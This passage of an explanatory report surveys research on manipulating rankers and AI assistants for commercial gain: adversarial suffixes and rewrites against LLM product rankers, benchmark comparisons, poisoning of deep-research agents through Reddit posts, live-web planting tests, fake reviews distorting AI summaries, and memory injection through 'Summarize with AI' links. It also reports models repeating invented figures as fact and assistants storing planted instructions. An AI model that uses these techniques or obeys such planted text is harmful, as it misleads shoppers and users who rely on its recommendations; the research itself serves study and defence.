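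BM25 can also protect a neural model that comes after it. Many search systems use a cheap method such as BM25 to choose perhaps 1,000 candidates and run the slower model only on those. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their attack works only if the altered document gets that far. Every document they tried to promote was already in BM25's top 1,000, and so were those in the MS MARCO tests of CRAFT. Even the "bottom" documents were therefore in roughly the best-matching 0.01% of the collection. Moving one of them up 940 places is impressive, but it doesn't show that a page on an unrelated subject could do the same. A page stuffed with the query's words would have a better chance of becoming a candidate, and would also be easier to spot. (A later section describes a benchmark for detecting altered documents.)

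### Recommenders

A recommender chooses items for someone who hasn't typed a query. If it uses text, it may turn an item's title, description and reviews into a vector and compare that with the items the user has viewed or bought. The user's history takes the place of the query, so a seller could raise a kettle's score by describing it in the same terms as the products its intended customers usually buy. To reach people who buy camping gear, the listing might mention campsites even if the kettle needs mains power and is unsuitable for most camping.

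Text usually determines only part of an item's score, though. In an invented recommender, the match between the item's text and the user's history counts for 20% of the score, the behaviour of similar users for 50% and overall popularity for 30%. A new kettle with a text match of 0.5, a behaviour score of 0.2 and a popularity score of 0.1 gets a total of 0.23. If its seller rewrites the description and raises the text match to 0.9, the total rises to only 0.31. An established rival with a text match of 0.5, a behaviour score of 0.6 and a popularity score of 0.7 gets 0.61.

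The rewrite would have mattered more if the recommender relied mainly on text for products that nobody had bought yet. With text weighted at 80%, the same improvement would have added 0.32. Text attacks are therefore most promising for new or obscure items. If shoppers see the kettle and ignore it, its behaviour score falls, which cancels some of the gain. But if enough of them buy it, the kettle gains a sales record that continues to count after the seller restores an honest description.

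An outsider has less influence through reviews than through the description. If the recommender averages the vectors of 200 reviews, one altered review contributes 1/200 of the average.

Success rates from search experiments can't be applied to recommenders, because those attacks targeted one known query. A seller who wants wide exposure needs a single description that works for thousands of different customer histories, and wording that appeals to campers may lower a kettle's ranking for people furnishing an office. Training a surrogate model is also harder. Anyone can type a query and record the results, but a seller sees only the recommendations made to accounts they control, and each account needs a believable history before its recommendations are useful evidence about real customers.

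## Moving a product up in a language model's ranked list

An LLM ranker reads all the candidates together and writes its list one token at a time. If the input describes ten kettles, then after writing "1." the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and so in effect to each kettle's name. The most probable name usually takes first place. The model then writes "2." and repeats the process with the first name already in the text. A seller who wants first place therefore has to raise the probability that their kettle's name follows "1."

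*Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls this listwise ranking. Language models can also score items one at a time, as the relevance models in the last section do, or compare them in pairs. In a listwise ranking, a rival's wording can change how the model judges the seller's kettle.

### Position and prompt

The order of the candidates in the input has a large effect on the answer. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025) measured this in *C-SEO Bench* with about 1,900 queries on subjects from Amazon products to news. For products, they gave GPT-4o-mini about ten descriptions and asked for the best five. With its description unchanged, a randomly chosen retail product rose an average of 2.77 places in the answer when it was moved to the top of the input and 1.78 places when it was put second, and fell 0.78 places when it was put last. Claude 3.5 Haiku was less sensitive,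 but the best position still raised a retail product by 1.61 places.

Sellers can't choose this position directly. But if the platform passes candidates to the LLM ranker in the order its search engine ranked them, a seller who raises a listing's relevance score also moves it earlier in the ranker's input. The attacks in the last section could therefore both get a listing onto the candidate list and put it near the top.

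The platform's prompt also affects the ranking, so an attack that works with one prompt may fail with another. The prompt contains the instructions to the model, the layout of the list and the form the answer should take, and sellers normally can't see any of it. Researchers can cancel out most of the effect of list order by shuffling the candidates several times and taking the median rank, but they have no such simple remedy for differences between prompts.

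### Rewriting and the origin of GEO

The simplest way to influence an LLM ranker is to rewrite the product's description. Aggarwal and colleagues introduced the term "generative engine optimization" for this in November 2023. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026), a survey of the research since then, describes their main experiment. Aggarwal's team gave GPT-3.5 the top five Google results for a query and had it write an answer with citations. They then rewrote one of the five pages in one of nine ways, such as adding quotations, statistics or references, and measured how much of the new answer the model attributed to that page, giving more weight to words near the start.

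Adding quotations raised the page's share from 19.3% to 27.2%, a relative gain of 41%. This is the main source of the popular claim that GEO raises visibility by "up to 40%". Keyword stuffing lowered the share to 17.7%. Martinez points out that the gain from quotations doesn't mean 40% more people would visit the page, or that a search engine would find it, because the researchers had already given it to the model. The shares also add up to 100%, so a page can gain share only if other pages lose it. Adding references more than doubled the fifth-place page's share and cut the first-place page's share by 30%.

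Researchers often call such rewriting "white-hat", meaning legitimate. But a language model that has to add statistics to a kettle listing may invent them, and Martinez notes that the original experiment did little to prevent this. A politely worded listing that rises because of an invented test result is still adversarial text.

### Suffixes optimised on the weights

In 2024, Kumar and Lakkaraju published a method, usually called STS, that adds a string of tokens to the end of an otherwise unchanged product description. It uses GCG, the gradient-guided search from the malware study earlier, to find tokens that make the model start its answer with the target product. The resulting strings tend to be gibberish. According to Puerto and colleagues, Kumar and Lakkaraju tested STS on ten fictitious coffee machines and tried to promote two of them.

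Tang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *StealthRank*, tried to make the added text more natural. Their program looks for a suffix $\mathbf{y}$ that gives a low value of

$$E(\mathbf{y}) = \lambda_1 E_{\text{rank}} + \lambda_2 E_{\text{fluency}} + \lambda_3 E_{\text{keywords}}.$$

$E_{\text{rank}}$ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model's answer begins with the target product. If that probability is 5%, $E_{\text{rank}}$ is 3.0, and at 50% it falls to 0.7. $E_{\text{fluency}}$ is high when the suffix contains words that a language model wouldn't expect, and $E_{\text{keywords}}$ penalises obvious promotional phrases such as "top choice". The weights $\lambda_1$, $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$, which Tang and colleagues set to 50, 1 and 5, determine how much each part counts.

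StealthRank adjusts a table of numbers instead of swapping words directly. The table has one number for every possible token at every position in the suffix. At each of 2,000 steps, StealthRank changes the numbers in the direction that lowers $E$ and adds random noise, which helps the search escape poor solutions. The noise shrinks as the search goes on. This procedure is called Langevin dynamics. At the end, the program picks the token with the highest number at each position.

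RAF, Xing and colleagues' method, builds the suffix from left to right. At each position it uses gradients to shortlist 512 tokens, then runs the model on each to measure its effect on the ranking and how natural it sounds. RAF gives more weight to sounding natural when a language model assigns almost all the probability to one next word, such as "steel" after "stainless", and can focus on the ranking when hundreds of words would sound natural, as after "ideal for".

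In the researchers' own tests on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, RAF gave its targets an average rank of 3.26 for coffee machines, 3.37 for cameras and 4.43 for books. Without any edit, products in a list of ten would average 5.5.

### Searching by repeated queries

An attacker without access to the model's weights can try different texts on the ranker and keep whichever does best. Pfrommer and colleagues did this in 2024 with TAP, a tree search that other researchers had designed for jailbreaking. *GEO-BENCH* (Nimase, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a version in which a second language model writes three possible suffixes for the product's description. The ranker ranks the products with each suffix added, starting from two random orders of the list. The second model then receives the results and writes three variations on each suffix. The search keeps the five best suffixes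 at each level and stops after five levels, or as soon as the target product ranks first.

The attack takes at most 144 rankings per product and took 74 on average. The attacker needs only the product's rank, not a numerical score. Someone testing a ranker through a programming interface could finish in minutes, but a seller on a live marketplace would probably need much longer, and rivals could change their own listings in the meantime.

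### What happened when one test covered them all

Until recently, researchers tested each of these methods with its own products, prompt and measure of success. Nimase and colleagues compared 15 of them on a single test, GEO-Bench, which is unrelated to the similarly named set of queries that Aggarwal and colleagues released. The 15 were the three suffix methods, TAP, a single request for a persuasive suffix with no feedback from the ranker, and ten styles of rewriting.

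The benchmark contains 83 lists of seven to ten items, mostly products. Each item was the target once while the others kept their original descriptions, which gave 729 targets. Every ranker received the same instructions, and each result is the median rank over ten random orders. Llama 3.1 8B was the main ranker, and the other three were Qwen2.5-14B, Mistral-7B and GPT-4o-mini.

The main measure is the normalized rank gain (NRG):

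$$\text{NRG} = \frac{\text{rank before} - \text{rank after}}{\text{list length} - 1}$$

A kettle that moves from seventh place to second in a list of ten has an NRG of 5/9, or 0.56. Moving from last to first gives 1, and staying in the same place gives 0. An average NRG of 0.1 means products in a list of ten rose by about 0.9 places on average. Because every item is targeted in turn, including those that already rank well, an attack that always moved its target to first place would average only about 0.5.

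The table gives the average NRG on Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o-mini, and the share of targets that moved into first place on Llama. It leaves out four rewriting styles that never gained more than 0.03 on any of the LLM rankers.

| Method | Kind of edit | NRG, Llama 3.1 8B | Moved to first place | NRG, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS | Suffix optimised on weights | 0.013 | 0% | −0.002 |
| RAF | Suffix optimised on weights | 0.026 | 6% | 0.013 |
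| StealthRank | Suffix optimised on weights | 0.031 | 10% | 0.034 |
| Single request | Persuasive suffix, no feedback | 0.053 | 7% | 0.053 |
| TAP | Suffix found by querying the ranker | 0.179 | 24% | 0.096 |
| LLM Guidance | Summary added at the start | 0.079 | 15% | 0.079 |
| Authoritative | Rewrite in a confident tone | 0.083 | 9% | 0.048 |
| Statistics | Rewrite with figures | 0.090 | 10% | 0.048 |
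| Citations | Rewrite with references | 0.098 | 12% | 0.070 |
| Quotes | Rewrite with quotations | 0.105 | 15% | 0.071 |
| Content Improvement | Rewrite combining several styles | 0.125 | 22% | 0.082 |

In a list of ten, these gains equal about 0.1 to 0.3 places for the suffixes optimised on the weights, 0.7 to 1.1 places for the rewrites and 1.6 places for TAP. The STS figure covers only 30 targets because the published code produced usable suffixes for only one of the five product sets.

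TAP's lead over Content Improvement was not statistically significant after a correction for the many comparisons, and the two were practically level on GPT-4o-mini. A seller who rewrites a listing once, without seeing the ranker's response, may therefore get much of the benefit of a long search. (A later section covers how easily filters caught each kind of text.)

The feedback mattered more than the skill of the model that wrote the suffixes. TAP and the single request used the same small model, but TAP gained over three times as much. Replacing that model with a larger one didn't help either method.

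Results varied widely between the five product collections, which the averages don't show. RAF gained 0.18 on the largest collection, nearly as much as the best rewrites, but lowered its targets' ranks on two others. On the smallest, which had three lists of ten products, no method gained more than 0.07. Nimase and colleagues weighted the five collections equally. Weighting every target equally would raise RAF's average from 0.026 to 0.097, but TAP and most of the rewrites would still do better.

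The methods ranked in a similar order on all four LLM rankers, but in a very different order on a model that scores each text separately. On that model, adding a summary at the start worked best, with an NRG of 0.288, probably because the summary repeats the product type and so resembles the query more closely. Adding quotations lowered the rank by 0.103. If a listing has to pass through both kinds of model, an edit could therefore raise its rank at one stage and lower it at the other.

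### Why access to the weights didn't help

The three suffix methods used the ranker's weights but not the test prompt. Each optimised its suffix under its own instructions and its own wording of the shopper's request. RAF, for example, selected tokens that would make the model begin a list in a particular data format, which the test prompt did not specify. There is no particular reason to expect that a suffix optimised for one exact prompt and answer will work when both change.

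Persuasive text transfers better, presumably because its effect depends on its meaning. If a listing claims that a kettle boils faster than its competitors, the claim is relevant however the platform words its instructions. TAP had a further advantage because it was the only method that received feedback on how its suffixes performed under the test prompt.

So the comparison was between an attacker who has the weights but not the prompt and one who can query the complete system. It doesn't refute the earlier argument for testing with full access, since an attacker with a copy of the ranker could also run TAP on it. TAP's suffixes transferred well from Llama to the other models, with gains of 0.160 on Qwen and 0.187 on Mistral. But those tests kept the same prompt, so they don't show how well TAP would work for an attacker who had to guess the prompt.

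Nimase and colleagues accept that suffixes might do much better if the attacker optimised them on the real prompt or on many different prompts, but they tested neither. A platform that relies on keeping its prompt secret would lose that protection if the prompt leaked.

### How the test changed the result

Published results for StealthRank differ widely between tests. On Llama 3.1 8B, Tang and colleagues reported an average rank of 1.46 in lists of ten. When Xing and colleagues tested the method on the same model and the same collection of products, the average ranks were 5.20 for cameras, 6.68 for books and 7.34 for coffee machines. The ranks for books and coffee machines are worse than the 5.5 expected without any edit.

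Xing and colleagues suspected that the target product's position explained the difference. They wrote that earlier tests had always put the target last in the input, so they shuffled the list instead. But Tang and colleagues say they put it last only while optimising the suffix, and that they shuffled the list for the evaluation, so position may not explain the difference.

GEO-Bench provides a cleaner comparison because it holds the text constant. Nimase and colleagues took the suffixes that StealthRank's published program produced and scored them twice, once with that program's evaluation script and once with their own. The average NRG was 0.25 with StealthRank's script and 0.05 with theirs. On the collection that the two earlier papers used, the averages were 0.43 and 0.03.

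The two scripts listed the products and worded the request differently, and only the new one took a median over ten orderings of the products. The old script also wrapped the input in formatting meant for Llama 2, an earlier model. The researchers didn't test these differences separately, so it's unclear which mattered most. Correcting the formatting while optimising the suffixes didn't help, as the new suffixes gained 0.031, compared with 0.051 for the old ones.

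Xiyang Hu co-wrote GEO-Bench as well as the StealthRank and RAF papers. GEO-Bench therefore reports poor results for attacks that Hu helped develop, which makes a biased test less likely. A platform that wants to know how vulnerable it is would still have to run the attacks on its own prompt, because a success rate measured on someone else's prompt could be too high or too low.

### When competitors rewrite too

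The rewrites did much worse in the earlier tests by Puerto and colleagues, even though many of the styles were the same. Only three of 54 combinations of style and subject significantly improved a listing's place, all for retail products or video games. The best result was an average rise of 0.36 places, from adding a summary to retail listings. Of those listings, 61% stayed where they were, 26% rose and 13% fell. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, no rewrite helped significantly, and every one lowered the average place of retail products. According to Martinez, another e-commerce test found that ten of 15 common GEO techniques made no difference or did harm.

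Part of the disagreement with GEO-Bench may come from the queries. Puerto and colleagues mostly used specific queries, such as real Amazon searches, while GEO-Bench used a general request that named only the kind of item. If a shopper asks for "a kettle", all ten candidates fit, and a confident description may decide the order. If the shopper asks for "a quiet kettle for a small kitchen", a listing that gives the noise level has an advantage that a confident tone alone can't provide. Neither team tested this explanation. The tasks also differed, since in one test the models had to pick the best five items and in the other they had to rank them all.

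GEO-Bench also changed only one listing at a time, which would be unusual in a real market. Puerto and colleagues increased the number of listings using the same technique from one to all ten. The average gain fell steadily and approached zero when all ten used it. This was unavoidable, because one listing can rise only if another falls. Similarly, in the CVs described earlier, a sentence of praise stopped helping once most applicants had added it.

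Each seller still has a reason to rewrite as long as sellers who do so move ahead of those who don't, even if nobody is better off in the end. Shoppers may be worse off if rewriting replaces useful details with boasts.

### Newer models

The four rankers in GEO-Bench are small or old by 2026 standards. Three are open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and the fourth, GPT-4o-mini, dates from 2024. GPT-4o-mini was the hardest to influence, and no method gained more than 0.099 on it, so newer commercial models could be harder still.

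Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026), in *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*, tested two newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They asked each for a shortlist of restaurants, hotels, wildlife tours or vegan pizza places in a particular city. The model searched the web, and the researchers saved the pages it found. They altered one page and gave the model the full set in the same order. As in TAP, a second model proposed the changes and revised them based on where the target business ranked, up to 20 times.

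The target came first in 62 of 124 trials, although in most cases it hadn't been on the original shortlist. When the researchers repeated the test 160 times with unaltered pages, the target never came first. They also tested each successful edit ten more times, and the target came first in 94% of those runs on Haiku and 58% on Sonnet.

The overall success rate of 50% is somewhat inflated, because 32 of the trials used only techniques that had done well in the first 92. In the first 92 trials, the rate was 61% for Haiku and 26% for Sonnet, but these rates aren't directly comparable because the two models had found different pages. When the researchers gave Sonnet the pages and edits that had worked on Haiku, the target came first only about a fifth of the time. Edits that had worked on Sonnet succeeded every time on Haiku in the one query where the researchers could test them. This suggests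 that Sonnet was harder to manipulate, though the two models also ran with different settings.

Persistence was important. Only 10% of all trials succeeded at the first attempt, and in the first 92 none did so on Sonnet.

Caville and colleagues also compared claims with instructions. A claim might be a ranked list of hotels with the target at the top, while an instruction tells the model to put the target first. In the visible text of a page, claims had an average NRG of 0.96 and instructions 0.21. Claims also did better overall in the two other comparisons, but in one of them neither kind worked on Sonnet. Sonnet sometimes recognised an instruction as attempted manipulation and named the page it came from. False claims are harder to recognise because honest pages contain similar claims.

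In one trial, general boasts about a tour operator earned it only an honourable mention. The second model then invented review figures like those the target model had quoted for the operator's rivals, and the operator rose to second place, though Sonnet still described the figures as the operator's own claims. When a later version of the text took the operator to first place, Sonnet presented them as fact. The researchers allowed false claims throughout, so their results don't show what an honest business could achieve.

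These gains aren't comparable with those in GEO-Bench because Caville and colleagues counted the best rank from up to 20 attempts. Most of their targets also weren't on the list to begin with, so they had the most room to rise. *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) has a similar problem. According to Martinez, it reports high success rates on four model families but always puts the target last in a fixed list of ten.

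### From a saved list to a live search

Nearly all these experiments give the altered text directly to the model. On a live system, a search stage has to retrieve the text first, and rewriting can make that less likely. Martinez describes SAGEO Arena, a test with about 171,000 documents that includes the search stage. When the researchers optimised only the pages' main text, the pages appeared in the top 20 search results 9% less often, and the final answers cited them 6% less often.

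An assistant may answer without searching the web. In one study in the same survey, ChatGPT did so in 57.8% of runs, so no page edited that week could have affected those answers. The study also covered four systems over 45 days and found that their sources changed considerably from day to day, so a product that ranks first in a single check may have done so by chance.

Pfrommer and colleagues raised products by about three places on a commercial Perplexity model that could search the web, but they gave it the addresses of the pages. Preference Manipulation Attacks, covered in a later section, also worked on commercial systems. Marketplace's *How easy is it to game AI search results?* (2026) mentions a researcher who invented a deodorant brand and got ChatGPT to recommend it over real products. This single success shows that such manipulation is possible, but not how often attempts fail.

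Evidence that GEO brings in customers is weaker still. Martinez discusses a website where visits from ChatGPT rose to 5.7 times their earlier level after the owners optimised some of the pages. Visits to the unchanged pages rose to 3.5 times their earlier level over the same period because more people were using ChatGPT. A statistical model attributed a further 1.8-fold increase to the optimisation, but a check using a false, earlier date for the change couldn't rule out chance.

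## Planting text in reviews, forums and assistant memory

Praise for a kettle is more persuasive coming from a forum of kettle owners than from the merchant, because readers assume that the forum writer has nothing to sell. A popular forum thread also tends to rank well in search already, so a seller who adds a comment to it doesn't have to get a new page retrieved.

Scientific papers give false text even more authority. In 2024, a team led by the medical researcher Almira Osmanovic Thunström put two fake studies of an invented skin disease, "bixonimania", on a preprint server. Tangermann reports in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* that within weeks chatbots including ChatGPT and Gemini were describing the disease as real, although the papers mentioned "Star Trek" and "The Simpsons".

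### From a comment to a recommendation

Suppose a seller recommends their kettle in a popular thread about small kitchens. The comment can reach a shopper's assistant only if moderators leave it up and a search engine indexes the updated thread. When the shopper asks for a kettle, the assistant turns the request into one or more searches, at least one of which must return the thread.

The comment may still never reach the model. Some assistants receive only a snippet of about 25 words from each search result, and others cut off long pages at a fixed length. Even if the model receives the comment, it may cite the thread for something else or recommend a different kettle.

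The seller doesn't need to know the shopper's exact question if the assistant retrieves the thread for many different wordings. A thread retrieved for eight out of ten questions about small kettles is a much better target than one retrieved for only one.

### A simulated attack on research agents

A deep-research agent answers a question by running many web searches and writing a report with citations. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) tested three open-source agents, all using GPT-4o-mini and Google search results. STORM researches a question from three perspectives. Co-STORM has several agents take turns discussing it. OmniThink builds a tree of subtopics and picks the three most relevant passages for each section of the report.

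The researchers, from Cornell Tech, first looked for pages worth targeting. They gave the agents 176 questions in 11 groups, on subjects such as restaurants, antivirus software and cancelling a subscription. Between 17% and 23% of the pages the agents retrieved were on sites where users write the content, mostly Reddit. The agents often retrieved the same page for different questions. OmniThink, for example, retrieved one YouTube video for 11 questions comparing products.

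Zhang and colleagues considered it unethical to post false recommendations on real sites, so they built a program that intercepted the agent's search results. For each agent and group of questions, they targeted the user-written page that the agent had retrieved most often. The program changed the results only when they included that page, adding about 13 words to the end of that page's snippet to recommend a fictional product or business.

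| Result | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which a search returned the altered text | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| Reports naming the fictional entity, all sessions | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |
| Reports naming it, only sessions that returned the text | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |

The last row is the source of the paper's headline figure of 38% to 51%. The abstract leaves out the condition, so a reader could easily take the figure as the share of all reports, which was 22% to 37%. The two are related by

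$$\Pr[M] = \Pr[E] \times \Pr[M \mid E],$$

where $E$ means that a search returned the altered text and $M$ means that the report named the entity. For Co-STORM, 0.606 × 0.506 gives 0.307. The equation holds because no report named the entity when the text hadn't been returned.

A system may mention a planted item without ranking it first. In one example, Co-STORM described a fictional Mexican restaurant in Austin as "highly recommended" and cited the Reddit page, but it listed several real restaurants first.

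Co-STORM cited the altered page every time a search returned it, because it added every snippet to its evidence without checking it. OmniThink was the agent most resistant to the planted text, probably because it selected passages by their similarity to the section it was writing.

The results also varied by subject. When a search returned the text, Co-STORM named a fictional roadside-assistance company in 67% of its reports, a fictional cryptocurrency in 30%, and a fictional product in 14% of its product comparisons. STORM never named the cryptocurrency. For questions about weight-loss supplements, none of the agents' searches returned the targeted text, possibly because health authorities' websites dominated the results. Each group averaged 16 questions, so the rates for individual subjects are rough.

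Zhang and colleagues call their results conservative because they put the planted words at the end of the snippet, but they also guaranteed that the snippet would include those words. On the live web, a search engine shows only part of a long thread and could easily leave out a recent comment. The researchers also chose their targets from the agents' own searches, whereas a seller would have to guess from ordinary search results. They did not test how long such a comment would survive moderation.

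A second test avoided the problem with snippets by giving the agents whole Reddit threads, typically about 1,000 words long, with about 130 planted words at the end. The program altered up to three threads for each group of questions. The fictional entity appeared in 18.8% of all Co-STORM reports, 30.7% of all STORM reports and 18.3% of all OmniThink reports. Longer threads diluted the planted text, but the agents could not separate one comment from the rest of the page.

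The Cornell Tech researchers studied commercial agents only by counting the sources that two of them cited for the same 176 questions. User-written pages made up 12.1% of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research but only three of the 748 from OpenAI Deep Research, which suggests that the two products may differ greatly in how exposed they are to planted text. The researchers didn't attack any commercial agent, although 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* described the research as showing that planted text could manipulate the agents behind tools like ChatGPT and Google's AI search.

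### Posts on the live web

*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested the whole path with real posts on harmless subjects. In March 2026, the researchers, most of them at Fudan University in Shanghai, asked ten AI search tools 120 questions and recorded the sites each one cited. For each tool, between six and ten of the ten most-cited sites accepted posts from ordinary users.

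In April, the researchers published articles on nine of the sites that the tools favoured, including Medium, YouTube and the Chinese portal Sohu. One set described an invented concept, another described an invented keyboard, and a third took a position on whether AI would replace junior programmers within five years. Every article contained distinctive names, phrases or numbers so that the researchers could recognise its content in an answer. They then asked each tool five questions about each subject every day for a week.

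| Subject | Tools that cited a post within a week | Answers citing a post | Answers repeating a planted detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Opinion on programmers | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |
| Invented keyboard | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |

The percentages count only answers from the day each tool first cited a post on that subject, and they leave out tools that never cited one. Over the whole week, 17.5% of the 1,004 answers cited a post and 7.5% repeated a planted detail. The researchers planned about 350 answers per subject, so the full-week citation rates were roughly 37% for the concept, 5% for the opinion and 9% for the keyboard.

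Search Engine Journal's *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* identifies the invented concept as the "Cactus Gravity Protocol". It was the easiest case because only the researchers had written about it. Even so, two of the Chinese tools, DeepSeek and Qwen, didn't cite it during the week.

The keyboard is closer to what a seller would want to promote, but the attack mostly failed for it. ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok and Google AI never cited the keyboard posts that week. The keyboard was as fictional as the concept, but the questions were requests for comparisons and buying advice, which the tools could answer from existing pages about real keyboards. Pages by other people may also have displaced the posts about programmers. Liu and colleagues can't confirm either explanation, because the subject, the competition and the type of question all changed together.

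A tool could also cite a post without using its content. Perplexity cited posts about the concept in 13 of 35 answers but never repeated a planted detail. ChatGPT cited them in 7 of 20 answers and repeated a planted detail in two.

The researchers then tried ten more invented subjects, including products, places and food, with one post on each of three sites. For nine of the ten, at least one answer cited a post or repeated a planted detail, and 32.4% of all 2,100 answers cited a post. Between zero and eight tools cited a post, depending on the subject. These findings make it less likely that the result for the first concept was a fluke, but the new subjects, like the first, had no earlier presence on the web.

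Where the researchers posted mattered more than how many posts they made. They wrote five pairs of matching articles about little-known travel destinations and put one of each pair on a site that the tools often cited and the other on a site that the tools rarely or never cited. In every pair, the article on the often-cited site was the first to appear in an answer. The most successful rarely cited site needed 20 posts to get any response. Forty posts on the researchers' own WordPress site got none within a week.

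Liu and colleagues deleted the original articles after 11 days, but the Chinese assistant Doubao was still citing the ones about the invented concept over the next four days. An AI search tool could therefore continue to rely on an old copy of a planted comment after a platform's moderators had taken it down.

The researchers also paid a Chinese marketing company $14 to promote an invented research topic. The company published 13 posts on five sites within 28 minutes, and within another hour Doubao cited one of them and repeated some of the planted details. The researchers made only one purchase, for a topic with no competition, so the result can't show how often such services succeed.

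These tests predate Google's May 2026 statement that its spam policy covers attempts to manipulate AI answers in its search engine. A later section describes the policy.

### Peptide sellers on Reddit

Moderators of r/biohackers, a Reddit community about supplements and experimental drugs, said that companies selling peptides and hormone replacement therapy had been posting there covertly so that AI chatbots would pick up the posts (Koebler, *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, June 2026). Peptides are short chains of amino acids, and companies sell some of them as grey-market compounds for fitness or longevity. In response, the moderators banned new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy.

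The moderators saw the posts and the pressure they put on the community, but didn't measure whether any chatbot had changed its recommendations. They also blamed a surge of interest in peptides and the spread of AI-written posts, so some of the material they wanted to stop may have been unrelated to manipulation. The ban prevents honest users from starting discussions of peptides, including warnings about them.

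Zhang and colleagues used their simulation to estimate what such posts might achieve. They gave Co-STORM 460 questions from Reddit communities about supplements, with one altered page promoting a compound that doesn't exist. Searches returned the planted text for 99 of the questions, and Co-STORM's reports named the compound for 46, or 10% of all the questions. This was below the 30.7% in Co-STORM's main test because the supplement questions were more varied, so a single page came up for fewer of them.

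Reddit is an attractive place to plant text because it was the most-cited site for both Google AI and Grok in Liu and colleagues' survey. But posting there is difficult. Many communities require new members to earn karma, a score based on other users' votes, before they can post, and moderators often delete promotional material. The Fudan researchers didn't use Reddit for their own posts.

### Reviews and the summaries made from them

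A planted review makes the seller's claim look like a customer's experience. One false review has little effect on a recommender that averages 200 reviews, but a review summary can be easier to influence because it covers only the subjects that reviewers mention most.

*End-to-End Aspect-Guided Review Summarization at Scale* (2025) describes a working system that selects reviews to summarize. The system identifies the features that each review discusses, such as price or noise, and whether the reviewer liked them. It picks the five most frequent features, samples the reviews that mention them, and has a language model write the summary from that sample.

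Suppose an AI summary covers the five subjects mentioned most often in a kettle's reviews. Of 200 honest reviews, 30 complain about a leaking lid, the fifth most common subject, and 20 mention the handle, the sixth. If the seller plants 15 reviews praising the handle, it rises to 35 mentions and replaces the lid in the summary. Only 7% of the reviews are false, but shoppers who read just the summary no longer learn about the leak.

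*AI Summary Overrepresents Fake Reviews* (Zhai and Ching, 2026) argues from a study of Amazon that this distortion happens in practice. Fake reviews resemble one another more than honest ones do, so they create more of the common themes that summarisers pick out. The study compares existing reviews and summaries rather than planting any, so its findings depend on correctly identifying which reviews are fake. It covers fake reviews whether people or machines wrote them.

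Language models make such reviews cheap to produce in large numbers. A seller could ask for 15 reviews that all praise the handle in different words, which would look varied to a reader but still count as 15 mentions of the same feature. According to *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025), neither people nor machines could tell machine-written fake reviews from real ones. (A later section covers the detection of fake reviewers.)

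A machine-written review can be honest, as when a customer asks a chatbot to tidy up rough notes about a product they own. *The Impact of LLM-Generated Reviews on Recommender Systems* (2026) considers this case separately and warns that even reviews that match the customer's real rating could make a recommender worse. If everybody's reviews have the same generic style, the recommender has less evidence of what each customer likes.

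Amazon said in 2023 that its summaries used only reviews from verified purchases, as Fortune (2023) reported. This makes each planted review more expensive, since somebody has to buy the product, but a purchase doesn't prove that the opinion is sincere. (The next section discusses who buys fake reviews and why.)

An overly favourable summary doesn't prove that reviews were planted. *Soft Deception by Design* (Quan and Shen, 2026) describes a positivity bias in the summaries themselves. If a summariser tends to soften complaints, its summary of an honestly reviewed kettle could be more flattering than the reviews. An experiment on planted reviews therefore needs to compare summaries of the same product generated with and without the planted reviews.

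Fake reviewers can also influence a recommender by reviewing products other than the one they want to promote. *LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2025) describes an attack called Agent4SR, in which a language model plays invented customers. Each customer gives the target product a top rating and a favourable review, and also reviews other products that suit its invented tastes. Those other reviews mention features of the target. If the target is a quiet, compact kettle, a fake customer might describe a toaster and a coffee grinder as quiet and compact. A recommender that reads reviews may then treat the three products as similar and suggest the kettle to people who viewed the others.

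The evidence on shopping assistants is less direct. ChatGPT draws on reviews, as described earlier, so false praise can reach it. Planted reviews could also affect an assistant's choice without it reading them, if it responds to ratings and review counts. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), an audit of sellers' influence on AI shoppers, cites work by Chu and Hou that converts the effect of an authority cue, such as an endorsement, into an equivalent discount, a higher rating or a larger number of reviews. Measuring the effect of planted reviews would require giving the assistant the same products with and without them.

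### Links that write to an assistant's memory

Many assistants keep a memory of facts and preferences between conversations, for example that the user is vegetarian or prefers short answers. If a company gets its name into this memory, the assistant may treat the entry as something the user asked for.

In February 2026, Microsoft reported that companies were trying to plant text in assistants' memory through "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. The button is a link that opens the visitor's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request to summarize the page and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. The visitor gets the summary and may not notice the instruction.

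This is a form of prompt injection, but the instruction reaches the assistant as the user's own message. A model trained to ignore instructions in web pages could therefore still follow it.

Microsoft researchers looked at links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found at least 50 different prompts from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries. All were real businesses, and one sold security products. Several prompts came from health or financial sites, and the most aggressive were written to store entire sales pitches in the assistant's memory. Free software for adding buttons with such links to a website was already available, which probably helped the practice spread.

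These figures count attempts. Microsoft didn't report how many people clicked the links, how many assistants stored the instruction, or whether any later recommendation changed. In a demonstration in its report, a fictional website appeared in an assistant's memory as a trusted source after a click, which shows that an assistant can store a planted instruction. The report's story of a finance director who commits millions to a recommended supplier is hypothetical.

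A stored entry can affect a purchase only if the user later asks about a relevant product and the assistant gives the entry enough weight to change its answer. Microsoft found that the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and it could no longer reproduce several previously reported behaviours in its own Copilot. Most assistants let users view and delete their stored memories, but someone who only remembers asking for a summary has little reason to check.

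## How a commercial competitor differs from a researcher

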